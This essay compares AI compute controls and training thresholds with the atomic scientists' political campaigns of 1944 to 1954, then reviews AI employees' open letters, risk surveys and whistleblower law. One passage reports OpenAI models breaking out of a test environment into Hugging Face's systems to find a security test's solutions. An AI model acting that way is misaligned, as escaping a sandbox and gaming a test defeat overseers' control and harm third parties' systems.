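Many reports describe large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China. American officials have also claimed that the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI trained models on Blackwell chips, which Nvidia is not allowed to sell there. According to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*, a recent study found numerical patterns in the weights of leading Chinese open-weight models that suggest the models were trained on Blackwell chips. Even if the study is right, the patterns identify only the type of chip, not whether the developer used smuggled chips in China or rented chips abroad. Renting chips abroad appeared to be legal until November 2026.

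It is hard to say how much the controls have slowed Chinese developers. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule on remote access "sets everyone back in China". Tencent wants the chips, so he had a reason to complain, but Chinese purchases support his claim. Companies there spent $2.4 billion in three months on chips two generations old, so they probably could not get what they needed from Chinese suppliers.

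Benchmark results, however, suggest that the effect has been limited. Chinese companies make many of the leading open-weight models, and in October 2025, three years after the first controls, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the most capable models by only about three months on average. A small gap could mean that Chinese developers need fewer chips than American officials thought, or that they got the chips anyway. Only the second explanation suggests that stricter enforcement would help.

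The controls may also harm developers in ways that benchmarks don't measure. A developer short of chips can use most of them to train one strong model, but then has fewer left to serve customers and run experiments.

### Training compute thresholds

The main attraction of a training compute threshold is that developers can estimate compute before they train a model, when regulators cannot yet measure what it can do. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations counts as having "high impact capabilities" unless its developer can show otherwise. The threshold does not forbid training such a model, but the developer must assess and reduce the risks it poses to society and report serious incidents.

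Ansari stresses that the EU and, under Biden, the United States relied on developers to report their own figures and had no independent technical means of checking them. The IAEA, by contrast, checks operators' records against the nuclear material itself.

A fixed threshold becomes outdated because the compute used for the largest models has doubled about every six months, a factor of 64 in three years. A threshold that applies only to the largest models today will soon apply to many ordinary ones. Ansari cites a proposal to raise the European threshold to $10^{26}$ and review it regularly. The Act lets the European Commission change the figure but contains no formula for doing so.

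Meanwhile, algorithmic progress lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. If the compute needed falls by a factor of $a$ each year, then after $t$ years a capability that once took $C_0$ operations takes

$$C(t) = \frac{C_0}{a^{t}}$$

The table starts from $10^{25}$ operations and shows what the same capability would need after three years.

| Reduction per year | Compute needed after three years | Chips needed to finish in 30 days |
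|---|---|---|
| None | $10^{25}$ | About 9,600 |
| 3 times | $3.7 \times 10^{23}$ | About 360 |
| 6 times | $4.6 \times 10^{22}$ | About 45 |
| 60 times | $4.6 \times 10^{19}$ | One, in 32 hours |

Barnett reports published estimates ranging from 3 to 60. The lower figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, and he also cites later work by Ho and by Scher. Compounded over three years, the two ends of the range differ by a factor of 8,000, so nobody can confidently say how long a given threshold will stay useful.

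The cost of reproducing GPT-2 is one check on these rates. It fell by a factor of about 2.5 a year over seven years, even with the help of cheaper chips. If the compute required had fallen by a factor of 60 a year, that alone would have cut the cost by a factor of nearly three trillion. A rate of 60 might describe certain capabilities or a short burst of progress, but it cannot have held for GPT-2 over the whole period. GPT-2 is one small model, however, and progress on larger ones may have been faster.

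Regulators cannot correct for both trends by moving the threshold. If they raise it to spare ordinary models, more models with capabilities that once worried them will fall below it. If they lower it to catch those models, they will have to supervise many more developers. Sastry and colleagues raise the possibility that control over compute can only delay people from getting a capability, in which case society would have to use the delay to prepare.

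### Is the window closing?

Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, thinks governments may lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide whether they want to. He describes an international agreement that would ban training above a compute threshold, gather large clusters of chips into monitored data centres and track every new chip. It would also restrict research that makes general AI capabilities cheaper to achieve. Inspectors might regularly interview researchers about their work. These controls would resemble those on nuclear research after 1946 more than anything AI researchers have experienced.

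Several developments could make such an agreement unworkable. Chips could spread to too many places to find, and better methods for training a model across many sites could make monitoring large data centres less reliable. Someone could also train or release a dangerous model. Barnett considers this and algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse. He also thinks nobody will be able to recognise a point of no return in advance, so governments should act early.

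A rough calculation shows how much the rate of algorithmic progress matters to his argument. Eight chips, which fit in one server, can perform about $10^{23}$ operations in a year. A capability that takes $10^{25}$ operations today comes within their reach after

$$t = \frac{\ln 100}{\ln a}$$

years. This is about 4.2 years if the compute needed falls threefold each year, 2.6 if it falls sixfold and 1.1 if it falls sixtyfold. If a government could slow the reduction to twofold, it would have 6.6 years.

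Limits on chips would slow algorithmic progress too if new methods take a lot of compute to develop. To test whether they do, Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 methods used to train two strong open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used for the experiments in the original papers. Nine of the methods needed almost none. For the others, the compute used grew about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than chips were getting cheaper.

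But many important methods had taken little compute to develop. The Transformer experiments took about $4 \times 10^{19}$ operations, which one modern chip could do in little more than a day. Barnett calculated that researchers could have developed about half of the methods with only the compute used to train GPT-2, or with only eight Nvidia H100 chips. He concluded that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

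His estimates leave out failed experiments and most of the later work needed to show that a method also helps large models, so the true amounts were higher. But researchers with less compute would probably use it more carefully. If the trend continues, the typical new method in 2028 will take about $10^{24}$ operations, and limits near that level might then have a real effect. The evidence therefore gives some support to the idea that controlling chips can slow the erosion of thresholds, but none that it can stop it.

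Barnett's near-term proposals are more modest than the full agreement. Governments would find out where existing chips are, require new ones to report their location, and keep chipmaking equipment in countries likely to accept inspections. He would also encourage small customers to rent compute instead of buying chips. A data centre can cut off a customer who breaks the rules, which is impossible with the owner of a smuggled chip. However, renting was the gap in export controls that BIS recently had to close. The main drawback is that the companies renting out the chips would gain even more power, a risk that Sastry and colleagues also raise.

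### Who can withhold chips

The Combined Development Trust kept uranium scarce for about five years at most, because the Soviet Union could prospect for more. Prospecting can't find a substitute for ASML or TSMC, so the shortage of advanced chips may last longer. But over time the shortage will do less to keep any particular capability out of reach. A bomb needed kilograms of fissile material in 1949, much as in 1945, but building a given model in 2029 may take only a small fraction of the compute it takes in 2026. Chip controls therefore have to change as the technology does, and even then they are better at keeping a rival behind the leaders than at keeping it below a fixed level of capability.

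The United States also has less control over chips than it had over uranium. In 1944 two governments worked through one agency with a single purpose. In 2026 the American government writes the most important rules, but it depends on Dutch machines, Taiwanese factories and Korean memory. It also has mixed purposes, and has treated the same chips as a security risk, a source of tariff revenue and a subject for trade talks. Nvidia can stop selling to China without an order from the American government, and the Chinese government has kept out chips that the American government had approved.

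China can also retaliate, because it supplies rare earths and metals such as gallium and germanium that chipmakers and other industries use. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that China's suspension of a ban on exporting gallium and germanium to the United States was due to expire at the end of November, and that its commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures against the new chip rule. Stalin had no comparable hold over the supplies Groves needed.

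## The atomic scientists' political action, 1944 to 1954

Physicists had little formal say over the bomb after 1942. The Army ran the project, Roosevelt kept scientists out of policy, and Groves limited whom they could talk to. Some still tried to influence how the government would use the bomb, first through private appeals and then, after Hiroshima, in public.

### Bohr's appeals to Roosevelt and Churchill

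Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and became an adviser to the Allied bomb project. By 1944 he was mainly worried about a postwar arms race. According to Ord, Bohr wanted to bring the Soviet Union in as a partner before the Allies used the bomb. *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (Byers, 2002) describes a wider proposal to consider sharing the technology with all nations, as groundwork for international control.

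US Supreme Court justice Felix Frankfurter arranged for Bohr to see Roosevelt, who was sympathetic but wanted to know what Churchill thought. Churchill angrily rejected the idea and told Frederick Lindemann, his scientific adviser, that Bohr ought to be locked up or at least warned. In September 1944 the two leaders signed a memorandum at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home, turning the proposal down. They also agreed that they might use the bomb against Japan "after mature consideration".

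When Einstein heard of this, he suggested bypassing the politicians and telling leading scientists in the important countries, which was similar to what Szilard had tried in 1939. Bohr refused because he thought they should respect wartime security.

Bohr's plan needed the consent of only two men, Roosevelt and Churchill, and it ended when one of them refused. Ord thinks there was little to lose by trying it, since Soviet spies already had access to the technology. But Roosevelt and Churchill did not know how much the spies had learned, and Ord is unsure whether the plan was a good idea given the information available in 1944. Stalin might also have taken the offer as an admission of what he already knew and kept building his own bomb.

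### Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos with the British team early in 1944. He had joined the project because he feared Germany would build an atomic bomb and thought only the threat of retaliation could stop Hitler from using it. By his later account, he was shocked to hear Groves say at a dinner that March that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union. Late in the year he learned that Germany had given up its attempt, and he asked to leave.

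Security officers suspected Joseph Rotblat of planning to spy for the Soviets. He was able to go home, but he agreed to tell colleagues that he was leaving because he was worried about his wife, who was in Poland. His departure ended his own work on the bomb but could not persuade his colleagues to leave, because they did not know his real reason.

Byers calls Rotblat a notable exception at Los Alamos, where few others questioned whether to continue. The physicist Richard Feynman later admitted that in the rush to finish he forgot to think about why he had joined. The project's leaders had also considered Japan as a target. In May 1943 its Military Policy Committee discussed dropping the first bomb on a Japanese fleet, partly because the Japanese would be less likely than the Germans to learn from a bomb that failed to explode. When an official asked Groves in March 1945 whether anyone was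 flinching from using the bomb, Groves said that he had heard no such rumours and that backing out would damage the reputation of everyone who had authorised the work.

### The Franck Report

By 1944, scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which Arthur Compton directed, had finished most of their work on reactors and plutonium and had more time to think. Younger staff organised discussions despite an Army order that they meet only in twos and threes. They did not know that senior colleagues were discussing the same questions, including Szilard and James Franck, a Nobel laureate who had left Germany after Hitler came to power.

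Szilard prepared a memorandum for Roosevelt in March 1945, warning among other things that an enemy could smuggle bombs into American cities by truck. Einstein wrote to Roosevelt asking him to meet Szilard, but the president died on 12 April with the letter unopened. President Truman's staff sent Szilard to James Byrnes instead. By Szilard's account, Byrnes thought that having the bomb would make the Soviet Union "more manageable" in eastern Europe. Szilard expected the bomb to start an arms race.

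Compton was also one of four scientists advising the Interim Committee, which Secretary of War Henry Stimson had set up to consider policy on the bomb. According to Atomic Archive, Compton's 2 June briefing on the committee's work set off a flurry of activity in Chicago. Franck and six colleagues, including Szilard and the chemist Glenn Seaborg, finished a report nine days later.

*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) first rejected ways the United States might protect itself alone. Secrecy would work for a few years at most, because foreign physicists already knew the basic facts. Buying up uranium would be an unreliable defence, because the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the world's land and very probably had its own ore. A larger stock of bombs would not help much against a surprise attack, in which an enemy with ten tons of fissile material could destroy most of the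 people and industry in at least 500 square miles. Without an international agreement, the country might have to scatter its cities and factories.

The committee thought that all the great powers would want such an agreement and that only mistrust could prevent it. How the United States first revealed the bomb therefore mattered. If it attacked Japan without warning, other countries would hardly trust it when it proposed to abolish such weapons. The committee suggested a demonstration in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of all the United Nations, the countries allied against Germany and Japan. The United States could then say, "You see what weapon we had but did not use."

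Franck and colleagues also addressed readers who thought international control was hopeless. They argued that if an arms race was inevitable, the United States should delay the start of the race and build a larger lead. This is a good argument against bombing Japan at once, but it also applies to a demonstration, which would show other countries that the bomb worked. The committee's case for demonstrating the bomb in a desert therefore depended on a real chance of international agreement.

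The Franck Report answered the objection that Congress would want something for its money by noting that the United States had large stocks of poison gas and did not use them. It also estimated that other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, which was much closer to the truth than Groves's estimates.

The committee accepted that, after a demonstration, the United States might use the bomb against Japan if the United Nations and the American public approved, perhaps after an ultimatum. Kirstein (2001), in *Manhattan Project Scientists and the Use of the Atomic Bomb*, blames Compton for hiding this position from Washington. In his covering letter, Compton wrote that the committee wanted to outlaw any use of the bomb in war. He also complained that it had overlooked the lives that a quick victory might save. Byers points out that this complaint was untrue,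 since the committee had written that the loss of international confidence might outweigh the American lives saved.

### A different question

Stimson's office passed the report to Compton and the other three scientific advisers, Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence. On 16 June they recommended telling Britain, the Soviet Union, France and China that the United States had made progress on the bomb and might use it, and asking them for suggestions on how to cooperate. But they rejected a demonstration and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

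von Hippel and Yoshida (2016), in *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb’s power*, notice that the advisers had changed the audience. Franck's committee wanted to impress America's allies, to make arms control possible after the war. The advisers asked whether a demonstration would make Japan surrender, which was a much harder test to pass.

Von Hippel and Yoshida consider two demonstrations that the advisers probably discussed. A night explosion over Tokyo Bay, which is about 15 kilometres across, could have left the land undamaged. But the fireball would have faded to a tenth of its peak brightness within about eight seconds, so few officials would have seen it, and it would have left no lasting evidence. A bomb on a mountain forest within 50 kilometres of Tokyo would have felled and burned trees over an area 3 kilometres wide, which officials could have inspected afterwards.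 Von Hippel and Yoshida think the forest demonstration might have influenced Japan's leaders as much as the destruction of two distant cities.

The Franck Report probably came too late. The Interim Committee had agreed on 1 June that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible. Byers cites historians who believe that Truman made up his mind with Byrnes later that day, ten days before Franck's committee finished.

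### The Chicago poll

In July Compton had the chemist Farrington Daniels poll the Chicago scientists. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, explains that he took the questions to eight section chiefs, who showed them to some of their staff. Each person chose one of five options and put its number in an envelope. Everyone voted on the same afternoon.

| Option | Votes | Share |
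|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the bomb in the militarily most effective way to bring a prompt surrender at the least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| 2. Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| 3. Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
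| 4. Demonstrate the bomb publicly but do not use it militarily | 16 | 11% |
| 5. Keep the bomb as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

About two-thirds of the academic staff voted, not counting the Argonne Laboratory and the patent division, which Daniels did not poll. Gizmodo quotes a slightly lower estimate of 150 replies from about 250 people.

The first three options allowed full use of the bomb in the end, so supporters of the bombing could say that 87% had accepted it. Opponents could cite the 83% who chose options 2, 3 or 4, which all included a demonstration. Mitchell counts the second way in *The First Nuclear Protest*, saying that more than 80% favoured a demonstration shot for the Japanese.

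The dispute is mostly about what "a military demonstration in Japan" meant. Daniels did not define the phrase, and the voters had no chance to discuss it. If it meant destroying a city and then pausing, the 69 people who chose option 2 had voted for roughly what happened at Hiroshima, and together with those who chose option 1 they made up 61% of voters. If it meant a harmless explosion or an attack on a purely military target, only the 15% who chose option 1 had clearly approved of what happened. On either reading, only 13% wanted to rule out military use in that war.

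### Szilard's petition

Szilard had started a petition on 3 July to put scientists' moral objections on record, even if the government ignored them. In the final version of 17 July, *A Petition to the President of the United States*, Szilard (1945) asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. He asked the president to weigh the moral responsibilities even then, including that of setting a precedent for atomic war.

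Seventy people signed, including Szilard and Eugene Wigner, but eleven had "junior" in their job titles, and many were biologists or chemists. Of the seven members of Franck's committee, only Szilard and J. J. Nickson signed.

The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) describes the original draft of Szilard's petition as a plea to avoid using the bomb at all costs. Kirstein compares the two drafts and finds that both allowed the bomb's use if Japan refused the terms. The second draft differed mainly in its milder language, and it left out a phrase about "the ruthless annihilation of cities". Kirstein's account is more convincing because he quotes the conditions in both versions.

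At Oak Ridge, eighteen scientists supported a version of Szilard's petition that also asked for convincing warnings about a new weapon. Two others wrote a counter-petition accusing Szilard of endangering security. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer persuaded Edward Teller not to circulate the petition, arguing that scientists had no business applying political pressure. Kirstein counts 171 people who signed or wrote something about the use of the bomb, including supporters of an immediate attack. That is about 2% of the project's scientists by Ord's rough estimate, though many others never saw a petition or did not know about the bomb.

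Truman never saw Szilard's petition. Szilard handed it to Compton, who passed it to Groves's deputy, Kenneth Nichols. According to the museum, Groves did not send it to Stimson's office until August, when Stimson was away and an assistant filed it as secret. Ord says the petition went through Byrnes, who opposed it, but he may be thinking of Szilard's memorandum from the spring, which Byrnes had refused to pass on.

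On 26 July the Allies published some of their terms in the Potsdam Declaration, including a promise that Japanese soldiers could return to peaceful lives. They did not say whether the emperor could stay. Ord objects that the declaration gave no warning of a new weapon, "unlike the warning Szilard had asked for", but the Oak Ridge scientists had asked for that warning, not Szilard. Truman arguably partly met Szilard's own condition without having read it, which suggests that the condition was quite weak.

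Groves was meanwhile looking for evidence against Szilard and wrote to Lindemann about him. Lindemann answered that Szilard had been careful about security "to the point of brusqueness". He also remembered Szilard's prewar idea that scientists should agree not to help turn chain reactions into weapons (*Groves Seeks Evidence*, Groves and Lindemann, 1945).

The fate of the other signers is less clear. Ord says that Groves fired many of them, but Kirstein found no evidence of a purge. Officials did draw up lists that sorted the signers into "important" and "not important" and recorded when many of them had left. Gene Dannen, who transcribed Szilard's petition, concludes that the lists were probably for retaliation. The museum says that few signers kept working on weapons, some because they could not get security clearance and others because they no longer wanted to. Many scientists would have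 left after the war anyway, so the departures alone do not show whether signers were forced out.

### The campaign of 1945 and 1946

Most of the atomic scientists at first supported the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The political scientist Donald Strickland, quoted in *December 1945* (Garisto, 2021), describes their elation, followed by remorse and a feeling that they had a duty to educate the country.

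On 3 October 1945, supporters of the Army's plans introduced the May-Johnson bill in Congress. It would have put atomic energy under a commission of officers and civilians and punished breaches of secrecy with up to ten years in prison. The administration and Oppenheimer supported it, but many younger scientists were appalled. They wanted civilian control and an international agreement, and they thought the secrecy rules would ruin their science.

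Scientists in Chicago sent telegrams to Los Alamos, and those at Oak Ridge telephoned New York. By the end of October the four main sites had agreed to send people to Washington to meet senators three times a week. They also formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which soon became the Federation of American Scientists. Truman had withdrawn his support for the bill before the end of November. On 20 December Senator Brien McMahon introduced another, which became the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and put a civilian commission in charge.

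The same scientists had failed in July, when Groves was able to hold back their petition. After the war he could not stop physicists from visiting senators. Newspapers had also shown the public what the bomb did, and politicians needed someone to explain it. The physicists had enormous prestige because they had just built the bomb.

The Army had also made the scientists easier to organise. Garisto points out that by collecting them at a few laboratories, it had created a network that did not exist before the war. A few people at each site could hold a meeting, find out what most of their colleagues thought and choose a delegate. In 1939 Szilard had needed weeks of letters and telegrams to reach a handful of laboratories. Some scientists also had political experience from the American Association of Scientific Workers, an organisation close to a trade union that they had founded in 1938, during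 the Depression.

Self-interest also helped the campaign against the May-Johnson bill, which threatened everyone who hoped to publish nuclear research, whereas demonstrating the bomb in the desert would have done little for a physicist's career. The scientists could also work with Congress instead of persuading one president who had already decided.

The scientists were less successful on secrecy. After news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke in February 1946, Congress tightened the bill until its penalties were harsher than those they had objected to in the May-Johnson bill. Their hopes for international control ended when the Baruch Plan failed.

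### The hydrogen bomb and Oppenheimer's clearance

Oppenheimer chaired the new Commission's General Advisory Committee of scientists and engineers. Its members had access to secrets and a legal right to advise, which Franck's committee had lacked. In October 1949, after the first Soviet test, they considered an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. Such a bomb uses a fission explosion to set off the fusion of light nuclei and can be hundreds of times more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb.

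All eight members present advised against it. Six, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, wrote that the United States should never produce such a weapon, because its main use would be to exterminate civilians. They hoped American restraint would set an example. Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the weapon evil in any light and suggested asking other countries to join a pledge not to build it. They thought existing instruments could probably detect a test, which would reveal a breach of the pledge.

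Other physicists, notably Teller and Lawrence, lobbied for the fusion bomb, so Truman had eminent scientists on both sides. At the end of January 1950, a few days after Klaus Fuchs confessed to spying, Truman announced that the work would go on. Ord dates the first American fusion bomb to 1952 and the first Soviet one to 1953, though the Soviet device got most of its energy from fission. A pledge might not have prevented this. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, later wrote that Stalin's government would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness.

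In December 1953 the Commission suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance. The charges covered his communist friends and relatives, false statements he had made to security officers during the war, and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. At a hearing the following spring, Teller testified that he would feel safer if public matters were in other hands. A three-member board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, and called his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing. The Commission agreed by four votes to one in June 1954, with Henry Smyth, author of the Smyth Report, dissenting. The majority cited Oppenheimer's character and associations and denied punishing him for his opinions.

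The law the scientists had fought for thus let civilian officials shut out the best-known of them. An adviser without access to atomic secrets could not learn enough to give useful advice, and others could see what might happen if they opposed a weapon. In 2022 the US energy secretary annulled the decision, citing a flawed process.

### What the scientists achieved

Ord concludes that the atomic scientists saw the main issues early and tried very hard, while "not obviously creating good effects overall". His judgment covers their technical work, which helped the Soviet Union through its spies and brought on the Cold War arms race sooner. He thinks racing Germany was reasonable given what they knew, although Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail. Most of the harm Ord describes came from building the bomb and from Szilard's efforts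 to interest the government in it. Some scientists lost their careers because of the later protests, but the protests probably did little damage to anyone else.

It is also uncertain whether the world would have been safer if Franck's committee had persuaded Truman. In July 1945 Teller suggested that using the bomb might make people understand how terrible it was and so help keep the peace. Von Hippel and Yoshida accept that a demonstration might not have created as strong a taboo as the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki did, and that Stalin might have started an arms race anyway.

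Other writers rate the scientists' efforts more highly. Strickland called their campaign perhaps the only sustained, organised political activity in history by scientists acting as scientists, and Garisto credits it with shaping the next half-century of science in government. Ord himself counts the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which Chicago scientists founded in 1945 to inform the public about nuclear dangers, as a major legacy. Rotblat became president of the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met to discuss arms control, and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with the organisation.

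These judgements are compatible, because Ord mainly asks whether the scientists made nuclear war less likely, while Garisto asks whether they changed American government. The effect on government is much easier to show. The scientists helped defeat a bill the president backed, and a civilian agency has been responsible for producing American nuclear weapons ever since.

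## AI researchers' and employees' collective action, 2018 to 2026

AI researchers have never worked under an army, as the atomic scientists did. They have written open letters and resigned in protest, and at one company nearly all of them threatened to leave. Their most recent large joint statement is *Pacing the Frontier*, which employees of the leading AI companies published in July 2026.

| Action | Who signed | What they wanted | What followed |
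|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven letter, April 2018 | Over 3,000 Google employees, later about 4,000 | An end to a Pentagon contract and a promise never to build warfare technology | Google let the contract lapse and pledged not to build AI for weapons, but dropped the pledge in 2025 |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Over 30,000 people, mostly from outside the leading laboratories | A six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4 | No leading laboratory announced a pause |
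| Extinction-risk statement, May 2023 | Hundreds of researchers and executives | Priority for the risk, alongside pandemics and nuclear war | Governments discussed the risk at a summit in Britain that November |
| OpenAI staff letter, November 2023 | Over 700 of about 770 employees | The return of Sam Altman and the resignation of the board | Altman returned within days, and most of the board left |
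| "A Right to Warn", June 2024 | 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Freedom to criticise their employers over risks | California passed a law in 2025 that protects some warnings |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | 1,134 employees at first | American support for an international effort to make AI development controllable in its pace | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, but President Trump opposed pacing |

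### Threatening to leave

Project Maven used machine learning to help the Pentagon analyse video from drones. About a dozen Google employees resigned over it. Only about 5% of the company's staff signed a letter opposing the project, but Google had little to lose by agreeing with them, since the contract was worth just $9 million, according to its managers.

A threat to leave works when giving in would cost the company less than losing the people. Suppose $n$ employees leave, each of them does work worth $v$ to the company, and the company can make up a share $s$ of that work by hiring others or using software. It then has a financial reason to accept any demand that costs less than

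$$n \, v \, (1 - s)$$

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of the company's employees then signed a letter threatening to leave. They risked little by signing, because Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had promised jobs to any who followed him. Many were also about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and buyers were unlikely to pay that if the staff left.

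The employees used their power to bring back their chief executive and remove most of a board whose legal duty was to put OpenAI's mission above profit. The board had given no safety reason for the dismissal, so the employees were not necessarily choosing money over caution. But employees who own shares put their own wealth at risk when they demand that the company slow down. No other letter in the table included a threat of mass departure.

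Researchers have leverage because their skills are scarce and many companies compete to hire them, and they can use it even before they start a job. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Dario Amodei's account of recruits who joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do. Mowshowitz likes the effect but suspects that some candidates name a practice to look like a good fit for Anthropic. Amodei also has an obvious motive to tell this story, though rivals could easily contradict him if it were false.

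Because researchers can leave for rival employers, they have power over a company but much less over the field. When Google gave up Project Maven, the Pentagon found other contractors, including the data-analysis company Palantir. A cautious researcher who moves to another laboratory brings the same skills to it and leaves the old team a little less cautious.

Automation may further weaken staff's bargaining power. *Pacing the Frontier* says the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, which would raise $s$, the share of staff's work a company can replace. In a hypothetical case where 100 researchers each do work worth $10 million, a company should accept a demand that would cost it $400 million as long as it can replace less than 60% of their work. Automation could also strengthen staff for a while, because a person who directs many AI agents does more valuable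 work. But the company would then need fewer people and could choose those least likely to object.

### How far researchers agree on the risk

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, organised the pause letter. Its signers included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Elon Musk, who announced an AI company less than four months later. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were among the signers of the Center for AI Safety's extinction-risk statement. The statement was a single sentence that called for no specific action, so executives could sign it and continue training models.

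Signatures do not show what people who declined to sign believe. Katja Grace and colleagues tried to find out with a survey in late 2023, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They emailed researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 answered, about 15% of those they reached. People with strong views may have been more likely to reply.

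One group had to estimate the chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%. Another group had to estimate the chance that this would happen because people could not control advanced AI systems, and its median was 10%. Losing control is only one way in which AI might cause such a disaster, so if $A$ is a disaster through loss of control and $B$ is a disaster through AI by any route, then

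$$P(A) \le P(B)$$

The median that should be higher is the lower of the two. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual gave contradictory answers, but researchers with settled estimates would not have produced this result. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more. The survey is therefore good evidence that many researchers take the risk seriously, but it doesn't reliably show how large the risk is.

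The respondents disagreed much more about what to do. Grace and colleagues asked what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower rate, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. But about 70% wanted AI safety research to be given higher priority. In 2023, a letter calling for more safety research could therefore have represented most of the field, unlike one calling for a pause. These opinions predate the security incidents of 2026 and may have changed since.

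In a survey of 111 AI professionals published in 2025, Severin Field found that 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that AI systems with quite different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as money and protection from being switched off. So some of the disagreement about these risks involves people who have never heard this argument.

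Other researchers know the arguments well and reject them. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called the idea of an AI takeover "preposterously ridiculous" in 2023. He thinks the wish to dominate comes from human evolution, not intelligence, and that engineers will build limits into capable machines as they do with aircraft. An incident in July 2026 counts against part of this view. OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports OpenAI's explanation that the models were looking for the solutions to a security test. Models can evidently do serious damage without any wish to dominate, though a break-in falls far short of human extinction, which LeCun's argument was mainly about.

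Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues objected to the pause letter for a different reason. They wrote that it dwelt on imagined future minds and distracted people from the harm companies were already doing by exploiting workers, taking data and concentrating power. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect the effects of AI to spread over decades because hospitals, banks and factories adopt new methods slowly. They would rather strengthen society's defences than limit who can build powerful models, because they think limits would concentrate power further. Their argument addresses harm from using AI in the economy better than it addresses what a model might do before anyone has adopted it, while it is still inside a laboratory, where the Hugging Face break-in began.

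### Legal protection for people who warn

Researchers who see a danger may not be free to say so. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company, although he stood to lose nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that OpenAI backed down after press coverage, and that the law would have given Kokotajlo little help.

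Kokotajlo and twelve others, six of them anonymous, signed "A Right to Warn". It asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and independent experts, and to support open criticism. It also asked them to protect people who made confidential information public after every other route had failed. Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect reports of illegal conduct, but the dangers that worried the signers generally came from legal conduct.

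The California Legislature passed SB 53 in September 2025, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026. *How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers* (Booth, 2025) connects the law's whistleblower protections with concerns that staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind had raised. SB 53 applies to developers who train a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Congress has been considering a broader bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, since Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025.

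| | SB 53 (California) | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (federal bill) |
|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Still pending in November 2026 |
| Who can report a danger that breaks no law | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| Which dangers | A specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk" | A substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security |
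| Minimum harm | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident | No fixed number |

Any employee in California can also report a breach of the law, and SB 53 created new legal duties for AI companies. Large developers, for instance, must follow their own published safety plans and may not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An employee who knows that a safety report is false can therefore tell the state attorney general.

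Under the law, an employee who goes to court has to show only that a protected report probably contributed to their dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers also have to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and share reports with their directors every quarter.

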